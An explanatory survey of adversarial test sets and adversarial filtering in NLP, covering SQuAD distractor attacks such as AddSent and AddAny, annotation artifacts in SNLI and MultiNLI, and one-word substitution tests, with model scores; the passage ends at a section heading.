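# Adversarial test sets for reading comprehension and inference, and how they differ from adversarially filtered datasets

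## Two ways to make a language test hard

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, measure progress on large collections of questions with known answers, called datasets. They train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) noted that the best system on a popular reading dataset scored 84.7 points against 91.2 for people, but doubted that it understood what it read.

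Researchers who shared that doubt built harder tests in two ways. Some wrote an adversarial test set, a set of questions that people answer correctly but models of a certain kind get wrong. The models had trained on ordinary data and saw the hard questions only when tested. Others used adversarial filtering, which repeatedly trains models on part of a dataset and replaces or removes the questions they get right in the rest, so that the training questions end up as hard as the test questions. Both methods produce low scores on questions that people find easy, and readers can't tell from the score alone which method was used.

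### Reading comprehension and inference

In reading comprehension, a model receives a paragraph and a question and has to find the answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which is central to much of the later argument. Crowdworkers, people paid online for small tasks, wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the text, so every answer is a stretch of words copied from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". To keep the questions from repeating the paragraph, the designers disabled copy and paste and reminded the crowdworkers to use their own words.

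A program can mark copied answers, and SQuAD uses two scores for this. Exact match gives full credit for an answer identical to a reference answer and nothing otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough", a pair that Rajpurkar and colleagues give as a typical mismatch between two people. Exact match is 0. For F1, the reference has four words once "the" is gone, the model's answer has two, and they share two. Precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of the reference's words that the model found, is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

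2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

When a question has several reference answers, the best match counts, and a dataset's score is the average over its questions. On the SQuAD test set, people scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the gap comes from people disagreeing about where an answer starts and stops.

In natural language inference, a model labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, rather than searching a text for an answer. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 crowdworkers saw the captions of photographs, without the photographs, and wrote one new caption per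 label. In the example from their instructions, the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" could be followed by "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

Captions describe concrete scenes in short sentences, so they leave out much of the language. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore repeated the exercise in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, using premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and the official report on the September 11 attacks. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, and its training set covers only five of the genres. The test set has a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

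### What a random test cannot detect

Researchers usually make a test set by dividing one collection at random. Rajpurkar and colleagues put 80% of their articles in the training set, 10% in the development set and 10% in the test set. A random division guards against memorizing, since the model was not trained on the test questions. It does not protect against a misleading pattern that runs through the whole collection. The pattern is about as common in the test set as in the training set, so a model that learned it in training can still use it to score points on the test.

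In a toy experiment, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape. At least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), give the right answers on pictures from the same source as the training set, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule the network learned.

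*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an even simpler example. A learner sees every string of 0s and 1s up to four characters long and must accept those made of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Of these strings, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings classifies every training example correctly and may well be shorter than the general rule, but it rejects every longer string that it should accept.

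The usual terms for this come from statistics. A distribution is the process that produces a body of examples, and two sets share a distribution when they are random parts of one collection. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, write the probability of an input x with an answer y as a product, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x). Here p(x) describes which inputs appear, and p(y | x) describes the task itself, meaning which answers go with those inputs. A test is within-distribution when both factors are the same in training and testing, and out-of-distribution when either differs. Adversarial test sets for reading and inference are usually intended to change only p(x), so that the questions look different from those in training but the standard for a correct answer stays the same.

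An out-of-distribution test isn't necessarily hard. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, then one of the strongest inference models, on MultiNLI. It scored 72.3% on the matched genres and 72.1% on the mismatched ones. The same trained model scored only 60.7% on SNLI, where a copy trained on SNLI reached 86.7%. New genres barely lowered ESIM's accuracy as long as the hypotheses came from the same collection effort.

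### Labels that leak from the wording

The people who write hypotheses keep their habits when the genre changes. Annotation artifacts, accidental patterns in a dataset that give away the label, often come from such habits. Inference data allow an unusually clean check for these patterns because the label is supposed to describe a relation between two sentences. A model that sees only the hypothesis should therefore do little better than always guessing the most common label.

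Two groups ran this check at about the same time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, took a neural inference model and removed the part that processes the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent. Poliak and colleagues' MultiNLI figures are for the development set because the test labels were not public.

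| Dataset | Most common label | Hypothesis only, Gururangan and colleagues | Hypothesis only, Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

A model that sees only one of the two sentences in each SNLI example can correctly label two thirds of the dataset. The cues it relies on also work in genres absent from training, where accuracy falls by less than two points.

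Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues to shortcuts that workers took when writing in a hurry. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", one worker wrote a contradiction by adding "not", a neutral sentence by adding that the woman wanted to help provide for her family, and an entailment by generalizing to "at least three people". Across the corpus, "nobody" and "no" are associated with contradiction, as is "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity in a photograph. Words like "tall" and "sad" are associated with neutral. "Animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, and both appear in the example about the dogs that every SNLI worker had read. Length is also a cue, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short.

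Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on a wider range of ten inference datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and on the other four it always guessed that label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had invented the hypotheses. But on one dataset that a program had assembled from older annotations, the model scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a system that saw both sentences was 80.6%. Careless writers are evidently not the only reason a hypothesis can reveal its label.

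Full models, which also see the premise, may or may not rely on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into the items their fastText classifier got right ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). DIIN, the best of three strong models they tried, scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They took this as a sign of heavy reliance on artifacts. The gap suggests as much, but hypotheses without a cue word may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is more than twice the accuracy of guessing among three labels.

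Using language models instead of crowdworkers to write the examples has not solved the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers received. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 72% on the human-written SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written versions. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a premise about another activity.

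Researchers still use the hypothesis-only check. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that models score 21% to 29% when given only the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and about 76% to 88% when given both sentences. A low hypothesis-only score is more reassuring if the model has trained on the dataset, because artifacts are specific to a dataset and a model that hasn't trained on it can easily miss them.

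### A cue word in a hundred questions

Simple arithmetic shows how the two constructions affect such a pattern. In an invented set of 100 questions with two answer choices each, a certain cue word appears in the right choice in 80 questions and in the wrong choice in the other 20. A model that has learned only to pick the choice containing the word follows the rule called the cue rule in the table below. The opposite rule picks the choice without the word.

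| Collection | Cue in right choice | Cue in wrong choice | Cue rule scores | Opposite rule scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Only the 20 exceptions | 0 | 20 | 0% | 100% |
| After deleting 60 of the 80 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |

A model that follows the cue rule scores about 80% on a random held-out sample of the full collection, so it looks competent. A tester who suspects the rule can build a test from the 20 exceptions alone. The model then gets every question wrong, while someone who reads the questions does as well as before. But the cue word still predicts the answer in this test, only in reverse. A model trained on questions like these 20 can reach 100% by avoiding the word, again without reading the questions.

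Deleting 60 of the 80 cue-following questions from the whole collection instead leaves 40 questions. The word appears equally often in their right and wrong choices, so the cue rule scores 50%, the same as guessing. Training on these questions cannot make the rule useful again, because the word no longer predicts the answer. Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, creating a new artifact that points the other way. Deleting all 80 cue-following questions from the invented collection would have the same effect. The researchers also warned that easy items can contain real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal, and that removing them gives a model less chance to learn it.

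The cue rule scores 0% on 20 of the original 100 questions but still answers the other 80 correctly. Bowman and Dahl (2021) observe in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that any model that makes errors could be given a test made up entirely of the questions it gets wrong. The zero is informative here because the tester guessed how the model works and chose the questions by the position of the cue word, and that guess could have been wrong. If the tester had just collected the questions the model missed, the score would have been zero whatever the model had learned.

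### The test alone, or the whole dataset

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two methods by where the test data come from. In the first, someone builds an adversarial test set whose distribution differs from that of the training data, as in the work of Jia and Liang, Glockner and colleagues (2018), and Belinkov and Bisk (2018). Jia and Liang, for example, added a distractor sentence to SQuAD paragraphs, and the average F1 of sixteen models trained on ordinary data fell from 75 to 36. The second method, filtering, shapes the training and test data together, so the dataset stays hard however one later divides it. BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, missed more than half of HellaSwag's test questions even after training on its training questions.

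*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced adversarial filtering, defines a dataset as adversarial for a model if the model will not generalize on it even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The 20 exceptions in the invented collection do not meet this definition, because a model that can pick up a cue word needs to train on only a few of them before the rest become easy.

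Later writers have not always distinguished the two methods. Hupkes and colleagues list SWAG among studies in which only the test part is specially constructed, although its 73,000 training questions were also filtered. Bowman and Dahl open by complaining about "adversarially-constructed, out-of-distribution test sets", but most of their objections are to adversarial filtering.

The meaning of a model's failure depends on what the model had trained on. If it had seen only ordinary data, its failure shows that it learned a rule that doesn't work on the new questions, and training on examples made by the same process as the test might fix this. If it had already trained on such examples, they weren't enough, at least for that model and that amount of data. Researchers often can't tell which case applies to a large language model. Hupkes and colleagues found numerous studies that assume a shift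 between training and test data without checking it, in some cases because the researchers had no access to the training data.

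## Jia and Liang's distractor sentences for SQuAD

Jia and Liang built their test by adding a sentence to the paragraph in existing SQuAD examples. This method can create situations that Wikipedia paragraphs rarely contain, while still using the questions and answers that SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote. Selecting hard questions from a collection, as in the invented cue-word example, works only if the collection has enough of them.

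One of their paragraphs is about football quarterbacks, including John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a neural reading model, answered correctly until Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." It then answered "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence is about a different game and gives a jersey number, not an age.

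### Scoring a model against an adversary

Jia and Liang define an adversary as a function A that takes a test example (p, q, a), made up of a paragraph, a question and the correct answer, and returns an altered example (p′, q′, a′). Some adversaries also take the model under test, f, as an input, so the alteration can depend on how that model answers.

SQuAD's ordinary F1 score is an average over the test set D. Adversarial accuracy is the same average after A has altered the examples:

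Adv(f) = (1 / |D|) · Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

The sum runs over all examples in D, and v is the F1 score between the model's answer and the correct one. The Elway question contributes 1 to BiDAF's ordinary sum and 0 to its adversarial sum. Each adversarial score applies only to one model and one adversary, and a model can do well against one adversary and badly against another.

Without restrictions on A, the number would be meaningless, because an adversary could delete the answer from the paragraph and every model would score zero. Jia and Liang therefore require the altered example to be valid, meaning that a person who read p′ would still give a′ as the answer to q′. It must also be close to the original, though they do not formally define "close".

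### Too stable, not too sensitive

Researchers in image recognition had already shown that noise too faint for a person to see can make a model change its label for a picture. The noise doesn't change what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same and the example is automatically valid. A model that changes its label is oversensitive, because it treats two pictures as different when they show the same thing.

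The closest equivalent for text would be to paraphrase the paragraph and see whether the model's answer changes. Jia and Liang decided against this because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and programs could not yet paraphrase reliably enough to keep the examples valid.

Jia and Liang instead targeted overstability, the opposite of oversensitivity. An overstable model fails to notice that a small change of wording has changed the meaning. For example, it might treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" as interchangeable, though they describe different events. BiDAF made this kind of mistake on the Elway question when it accepted a sentence about Champ Bowl XXXIV as an answer to a question about Super Bowl XXXIII, although the change in its answer can look like oversensitivity.

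In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) argue that reading models have both weaknesses. In their example, a text names New York as the largest city in America since the 1790s and Philadelphia as the largest in the 1780s. The question asks for the largest city in America in the 1790s. If "America" in the question is changed to "Canada", a model may still answer "New York", although the text doesn't answer the new question. If "1790s" is changed to "nineties of the 18th century", the model may switch to "Philadelphia". Zhou and colleagues trace both mistakes to the lists of numbers, called vectors, that models use to represent words. "America" and "Canada" have very similar vectors, while two phrases with the same meaning can have very different ones.

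An adversary can exploit overstability by adding a distractor sentence s to the end of the paragraph and leaving the original text, question and answer unchanged, which gives (p + s, q, a). The example stays valid as long as s does not contradict the correct answer, so a human checker can concentrate on one sentence. Jia and Liang call the decision to put s at the end somewhat arbitrary. The beginning would also have worked, although readers expect a paragraph's first sentence to introduce its topic. A sentence added in the middle might have separated a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

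### How AddSent writes a distractor

Jia and Liang's main adversary, AddSent, produces a sentence that resembles the question but is about something else. Their running example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The program first changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with opposites from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a published set of word vectors. "Domestic" becomes "foreign" and "ABC" becomes "NBC", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" A sentence that answers the new question should not contradict the answer to the old one. If Zhou and colleagues are right about similar vectors, choosing the nearest word also makes the change hard for a model to detect. If the program finds no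 word to change, it leaves the example as it was.

To supply a fake answer to the new question, Jia and Liang defined 26 answer types, mostly kinds of names and parts of speech that standard language software can recognize, and chose one fake answer for each type by hand. For a person, the fake answer is always "Jeff Dean". The software recognized the correct answer to the ABC question only as a proper noun, so its fake answer is the one for proper nouns, "Central Park". This small, fixed set of fake answers matters when models train on AddSent's sentences.

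About 50 handwritten rules then turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. For questions made of "what" or "which", a noun phrase and a verb phrase, one rule links the noun phrase to the fake answer with "of" and keeps the verb phrase. This produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

Because the rules can produce clumsy or ungrammatical sentences, five crowdworkers independently edit each one, which gives up to five versions. Three other crowdworkers remove versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer. If none remain, the adversary returns the original paragraph without a distractor.

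AddSent then runs the model on every surviving version and keeps the one with the worst answer. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, write this rule as a minimum. With p₁ to p₅ for the altered paragraphs, the score for a question is

min v((pᵢ, q, a), f), for i = 1, …, 5

AddSent needs to see only the model's answers for this, and nothing of its inner workings.

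### Adversaries with less access and with more

AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, without running the model. Suppose a question has five approved sentences and only one causes a model to answer incorrectly. AddSent always selects that sentence, so the model scores 0. AddOneSent selects it one time in five, so the model scores 0.8 on average.

AddOneSent relies only on Jia and Liang's guess that reading models are overstable. It doesn't use the model's errors to select sentences, so a low score on it is direct evidence for their guess.

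AddAny has much more freedom, and it needs much more access. It adds ten words that do not have to form a sentence, and it searches for the ten that do the most damage:

1. The program fills the ten positions with random words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent words in a standard collection of English.
2. It goes through the positions in random order. For each one, the candidates are 20 random common words plus all the words of the question.
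3. It tries every candidate in that position, runs the model each time, and keeps the word that lowers the model's expected F1 the most.
4. It repeats this for up to six passes and stops as soon as the model's answer shares no word with the correct one. If three passes have not been enough, it adds four new random starting sequences and searches from all of them in parallel.

Expected F1 is the average F1 of the model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The search uses it because replacing one word rarely changes the model's final answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and a completely wrong answer 0.1, for an expected F1 of 0.9. If a new word moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the final answer and its F1 stay the same, but expected F1 falls to 0.7, so the search can keep the word and build on it. AddAny therefore works only on models that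 report their probabilities. It is also slow. For a ten-word question, the search tries up to 30 words in each of ten positions, which takes about 300 runs of the model per pass. Jia and Liang mention thousands of runs for a single example.

Both AddSent and AddAny can distract a model by repeating words from the question. To test whether a model could be distracted without this repetition, Jia and Liang also ran AddCommon, which runs AddAny's search with only common words as candidates.

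### Scores of the sixteen models

Jia and Liang used SQuAD's development set because the test set is not public. They drew 1,000 questions from it at random, since the word searches were too slow for a larger sample. They designed the adversaries while working with BiDAF and another neural model, Match-LSTM. Each had a single-model version and an ensemble version, which combines several trained copies. The table gives F1 scores.

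| | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The average over the four models fell from 75.7 to 31.3 under AddSent and to 6.7 under AddAny. The BiDAF ensemble had the best score on the original paragraphs and the worst under AddAny. AddCommon, which uses no words from the question, still lowered the average to 46.1.

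Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve published models that they had not used during development, to check whether its success depended on quirks of the four models they had used. They left out AddAny because some of the twelve do not output probabilities. Over all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The twelve new models averaged about 38 under attack, somewhat better than the original four, but still lost about half of their score.

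The sixteen models average 46.6 under AddOneSent, so about ten points of the fall under AddSent come from choosing the worst version for each model. The other roughly 29 points are lost even when sentences are not selected based on the model's errors.

Models that scored higher on the original paragraphs did not always score higher with distractors. Dynamic Chunk Reader scored below the BiDAF ensemble on the original paragraphs, at 69.3, but above it under AddSent, at 37.8 to the ensemble's 34.2. The most robust model was Mnemonic Reader, whose single version fell from 78.5 to 46.6. Jia and Liang suggest that one of its layers, which relates distant parts of the paragraph to each other, helps it collect all the evidence for the correct answer, but they did not test this.

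### People reading the same paragraphs

Jia and Liang also tested people, because low model scores would mean little if the added sentences misled humans too. They showed each original and altered paragraph to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

Most of the 13.1 points that people lose under AddSent probably come from the scoring rule, which counts the worst result over up to five versions of a question. People make occasional mistakes whatever the paragraph contains. If each group of three workers independently got a question wrong 8% of the time, at least one of five groups would get it wrong about 34% of the time (1 − 0.92⁵), even if all five read the same unaltered paragraph. A trained reading model normally gives the same answer to the same text, so repeated trials would not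 lower its score.

AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it gives each question only one trial. People lose 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen models lose almost 29 on average. Also, when people answered correctly at first but wrongly under AddSent, only 27.3% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

Jia and Liang themselves also read 100 of the AddSent examples that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble, looking for invalid ones. In one, the added sentence arguably answered the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with the related word "Islamic". Seven others had minor grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." They found no contradictions in 100 AddAny examples, whose added words were gibberish.

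### Where the wrong answers came from

To separate the effect of the distractor from ordinary errors, Jia and Liang looked only at questions that a model had answered exactly right before the change. When one of the four main models then failed under AddSent, its answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, so the failures weren't just due to the paragraph being longer.

BiDAF's answer occasionally covered both sentences. BiDAF predicts an answer's start and end separately, and the distractor could affect only the end. In 5.0% of the single model's failures, the answer was more than 29 words long, longer than any correct answer in the development set.

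Jia and Liang read 100 of the failures. The added sentence changed a name in 75 of them, replaced a word with its opposite in 33, and changed a number or date in 17, with some sentences making more than one of these changes. Some weak distractors still worked. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

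Models were misled less often when the original paragraph repeated the question's wording. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble answered correctly despite the distractor, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. This is what one would expect from a model that matches words, because a distractor with at least one altered word is unlikely to match the question better than the sentence containing the real answer if that sentence repeats a long piece of the question.

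Models were also less likely to be fooled when the question was short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes and 11.8% of its failures. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which may remove most of the distractor's resemblance to a short question but leaves many matching words in a long one, so the distractor still looks relevant. Neither pattern proves that the models relied on matching words, since questions that copy the paragraph may be easier for other reasons. But both are hard to explain if the models understood what the questions asked.

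### Whether the same sentences fool other models

AddSent and AddAny choose what to add by running a particular model, so Jia and Liang tested each of the four main models on the examples that had lowered the others' scores the most.

The distractors AddSent chose for one model also worked well against others. The single Match-LSTM model scored 39.0 with a random approved sentence and 27.3 with the sentences that hurt it most. It scored 32.7 with the sentences that hurt the BiDAF ensemble most, so about half of the extra drop remained. Some distractors are evidently more effective than others against several models.

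AddAny's word sequences were much more specific to the model they targeted. The sequences found for the BiDAF ensemble reduced its score to 2.7 and the single BiDAF model's score to 25.0, but Match-LSTM's two versions still scored 48.8 and 51.1. Both Match-LSTM scores were well below those on the original paragraphs.

The later models BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, which learn from large amounts of general text before they train on SQuAD, were affected even less by sequences made for other models. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) tested them on the AddAny and AddCommon examples that Jia and Liang had made for the older models. They reported each model's lowest exact-match score across the available sets. RoBERTa's score fell from 85.8% to 77.3% on AddAny and to 84.3% on AddCommon. Match-LSTM's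 score, on sets made for other models, fell from 60.8% to 35.7% on AddAny and to 52.5% on AddCommon.

RoBERTa's small losses are weak evidence that it is robust, because these ten-word sequences came from searches against BiDAF and Match-LSTM. AddAny is designed to search against the model under test, and a new search against RoBERTa could well find more damaging sequences. AddSent's sentences make a better permanent test set because they rely on a weakness that many models share.

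### Later models on the same distractors

Pretrained models narrowed the gap on AddSent and AddOneSent over several years, but their early scores were low. In September 2019, *QAInfomax* reported that the smaller version of BERT had an F1 of 51.0 on AddSent and 63.4 on AddOneSent. Two months later, *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, by Yang, Cui and colleagues, reported 61.0 and 71.1 for the larger version. That model scored 91.4 on ordinary SQuAD questions, which is above the human score, but AddSent's one added sentence lowered its F1 by 30 points.

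Yang and colleagues also trained BERT to withstand small changes to its word vectors, the closest counterpart in text to faint noise in a picture. This raised BERT's ordinary score by one point and its AddSent score only to 63.5, so training against oversensitivity evidently does little for overstability. Their comparison also includes KAR, a model that looks up word relations in WordNet, which scored only 83.5 on ordinary questions but 60.1 on AddSent, almost as high as BERT. KAR may have had an advantage on this test because AddSent takes its opposites from WordNet.

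Scores rose further in 2020. In February, Aspillaga and colleagues reported that RoBERTa had exact-match scores of 61.5% on AddSent and 70.3% on AddOneSent. In April, Miller and colleagues published AddSent results for many models from SQuAD's public leaderboard. XLNet scored 95.1 F1 on ordinary questions and 76.5 on AddSent, where the best score was 77.2. Across these models, each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.5 extra points on AddSent. But AddSent scores varied around that trend much more than scores on new test sets that Miller and colleagues had collected from ordinary text. For example, two versions of XLNet that both scored 94.9 on ordinary questions scored 68.9 and 77.2 on AddSent.

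In May 2023, *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues) reported higher F1 scores for the large DeBERTa, a later pretrained model. It scored 86.5 on AddSent and 89.1 on AddOneSent, where the human score is 89.2. But the paper also gives the smaller BERT 65.7 on AddSent, nearly 15 points more than *QAInfomax* does. A difference that large suggests that Wu, Liu and colleagues did not take the worst of the five versions, and DeBERTa's scores may be too high for the same reason. Its lead of about 20 points over BERT is easier to trust, because both scores come from the same experiment.

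A result from January 2026 has the same problem. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) trained two versions of another pretrained model, ELECTRA, on SQuAD alone. On AddSent, exact match fell from 85.5% to 68.9% for the version with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and from 78.2% to 54.0% for the version with 14 million. Jia and Liang used 1,000 questions, but Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's error analysis covers 3,560 items, so they apparently scored each version of a paragraph separately. That is more lenient than counting only the worst version, and the models still lost 16.6 and 24.2 points. Both models are tiny by current standards, so their losses are a poor guide to how large language models would perform.

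Large language models usually answer from instructions in a prompt, without separate training on SQuAD. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) found that GPT models were much more robust than BERT-type models on AddSentDiverse, a version of AddSent with more varied distractors. However, *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that GPT-4 could still lose 14 F1 points when given four misleading paragraphs.

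## One-word changes and added phrases in inference tests

Jia and Liang's method does not transfer directly to natural language inference, because an inference label describes how two whole sentences relate, and almost any new content in either sentence can change it. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) changed one word and worked out the new label. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) mostly made changes that keep the original label, such as adding phrases that are always true.

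### Replacing a single word

Glockner and colleagues took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word in the premise. The replacement could also be a short phrase, so "The man is holding a saxophone" could become "The man is holding an electric guitar". This pair is labeled a contradiction under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same event and that a caption would have mentioned both instruments if the man were holding both.

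The kind of replacement usually determines the label. A synonym or a more general word gives entailment, as when "very sad" becomes "very unhappy". An opposite or another member of the same category gives contradiction. The researchers also produced a few neutral pairs by accident. For example, a couple drinking wine may or may not be drinking champagne.

Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training set and in the GloVe word vectors that the models used, so no model could fail just because a word was new to it. The words came mainly from websites for English learners. The median word appears in about 150 training examples, but some are much rarer or more common. "Portugal" appears in one and "man" in 248,051. To remove nonsense such as "Michael Syria", made from "Michael Jordan", the researchers dropped sentences in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that occurs fewer than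 ten times in Wikipedia.

Three crowdworkers then judged whether the sentences in each pair describe the same event, whether the hypothesis adds information, and whether it is incorrect or ungrammatical. A single "yes" to the last question removed the pair. Otherwise, the majority decided the label. Pairs describing different events were labeled contradiction, and pairs describing the same event were labeled neutral if the hypothesis added information and entailment if it did not.

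The final set has 8,193 pairs: 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimate that people score 94.1% on it, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's test set. But a program that always answers "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system in their paper. They therefore advise against training on the set or using it as the main test of a model. The models' low scores are still informative, because the three labels are about equally common in SNLI, so training on it could not have taught the models to prefer contradiction.

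The labels are also a little inconsistent. *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a premise about a market seller's tomatoes. The pair that replaces "tomatoes" with "carrots" is labeled neutral, while the one that uses "pumpkins" is labeled contradiction.

### Which words the models confused

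Glockner and colleagues tested three ordinary neural models. Decomposable Attention compares words across the two sentences without regard to their order. The stacked encoder converts each sentence separately into a vector. ESIM processes the words in order and also compares them across sentences. They also tested KIM, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet, and a simple rule that looks up the original word and its replacement in WordNet and chooses the label based on how the two are related. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on SNLI.

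| System | SNLI test set | One-word test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | −32.8 |
| Stacked encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | −23.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | −22.3 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | −5.1 |
| WordNet rule | – | 85.8 | – |

Adding MultiNLI to the training data raised the three ordinary models' scores on the new set by 6 to 14 points, but all three stayed below 75%. Their accuracy also varied enormously between categories of words:

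| Category | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | Stacked encoder | ESIM | KIM | WordNet rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 894 | 97.5 | 86.1 | 99.7 | 92.1 | 70.5 |
| Colors | 699 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Drinks | 731 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 63.7 | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Countries | 613 | 15.2 | 66.2 | 25.4 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
| Ordinals ("fifth", "16th") | 663 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 21.0 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
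| Planets | 60 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

The high scores on synonyms probably don't reflect knowledge of synonyms. A model that answers "entailment" whenever two sentences share nearly all their words would get the synonym pairs right and the contradictions wrong. Jia and Liang found the same overstability in reading models.

Glockner and colleagues found that ESIM did better on word pairs that had appeared more often in SNLI's training contradictions, with one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. Its accuracy was 40.2% for pairs that had never appeared this way, 70.6% for one to four appearances and 98.5% for a hundred or more. ESIM had seen the individual words in training, but often not examples showing that they exclude each other. Decomposable Attention's accuracy fell from 46.2% for pairs with moderately similar word vectors to 20.2% for pairs with the most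 similar ones.

### Supplying the missing word relations

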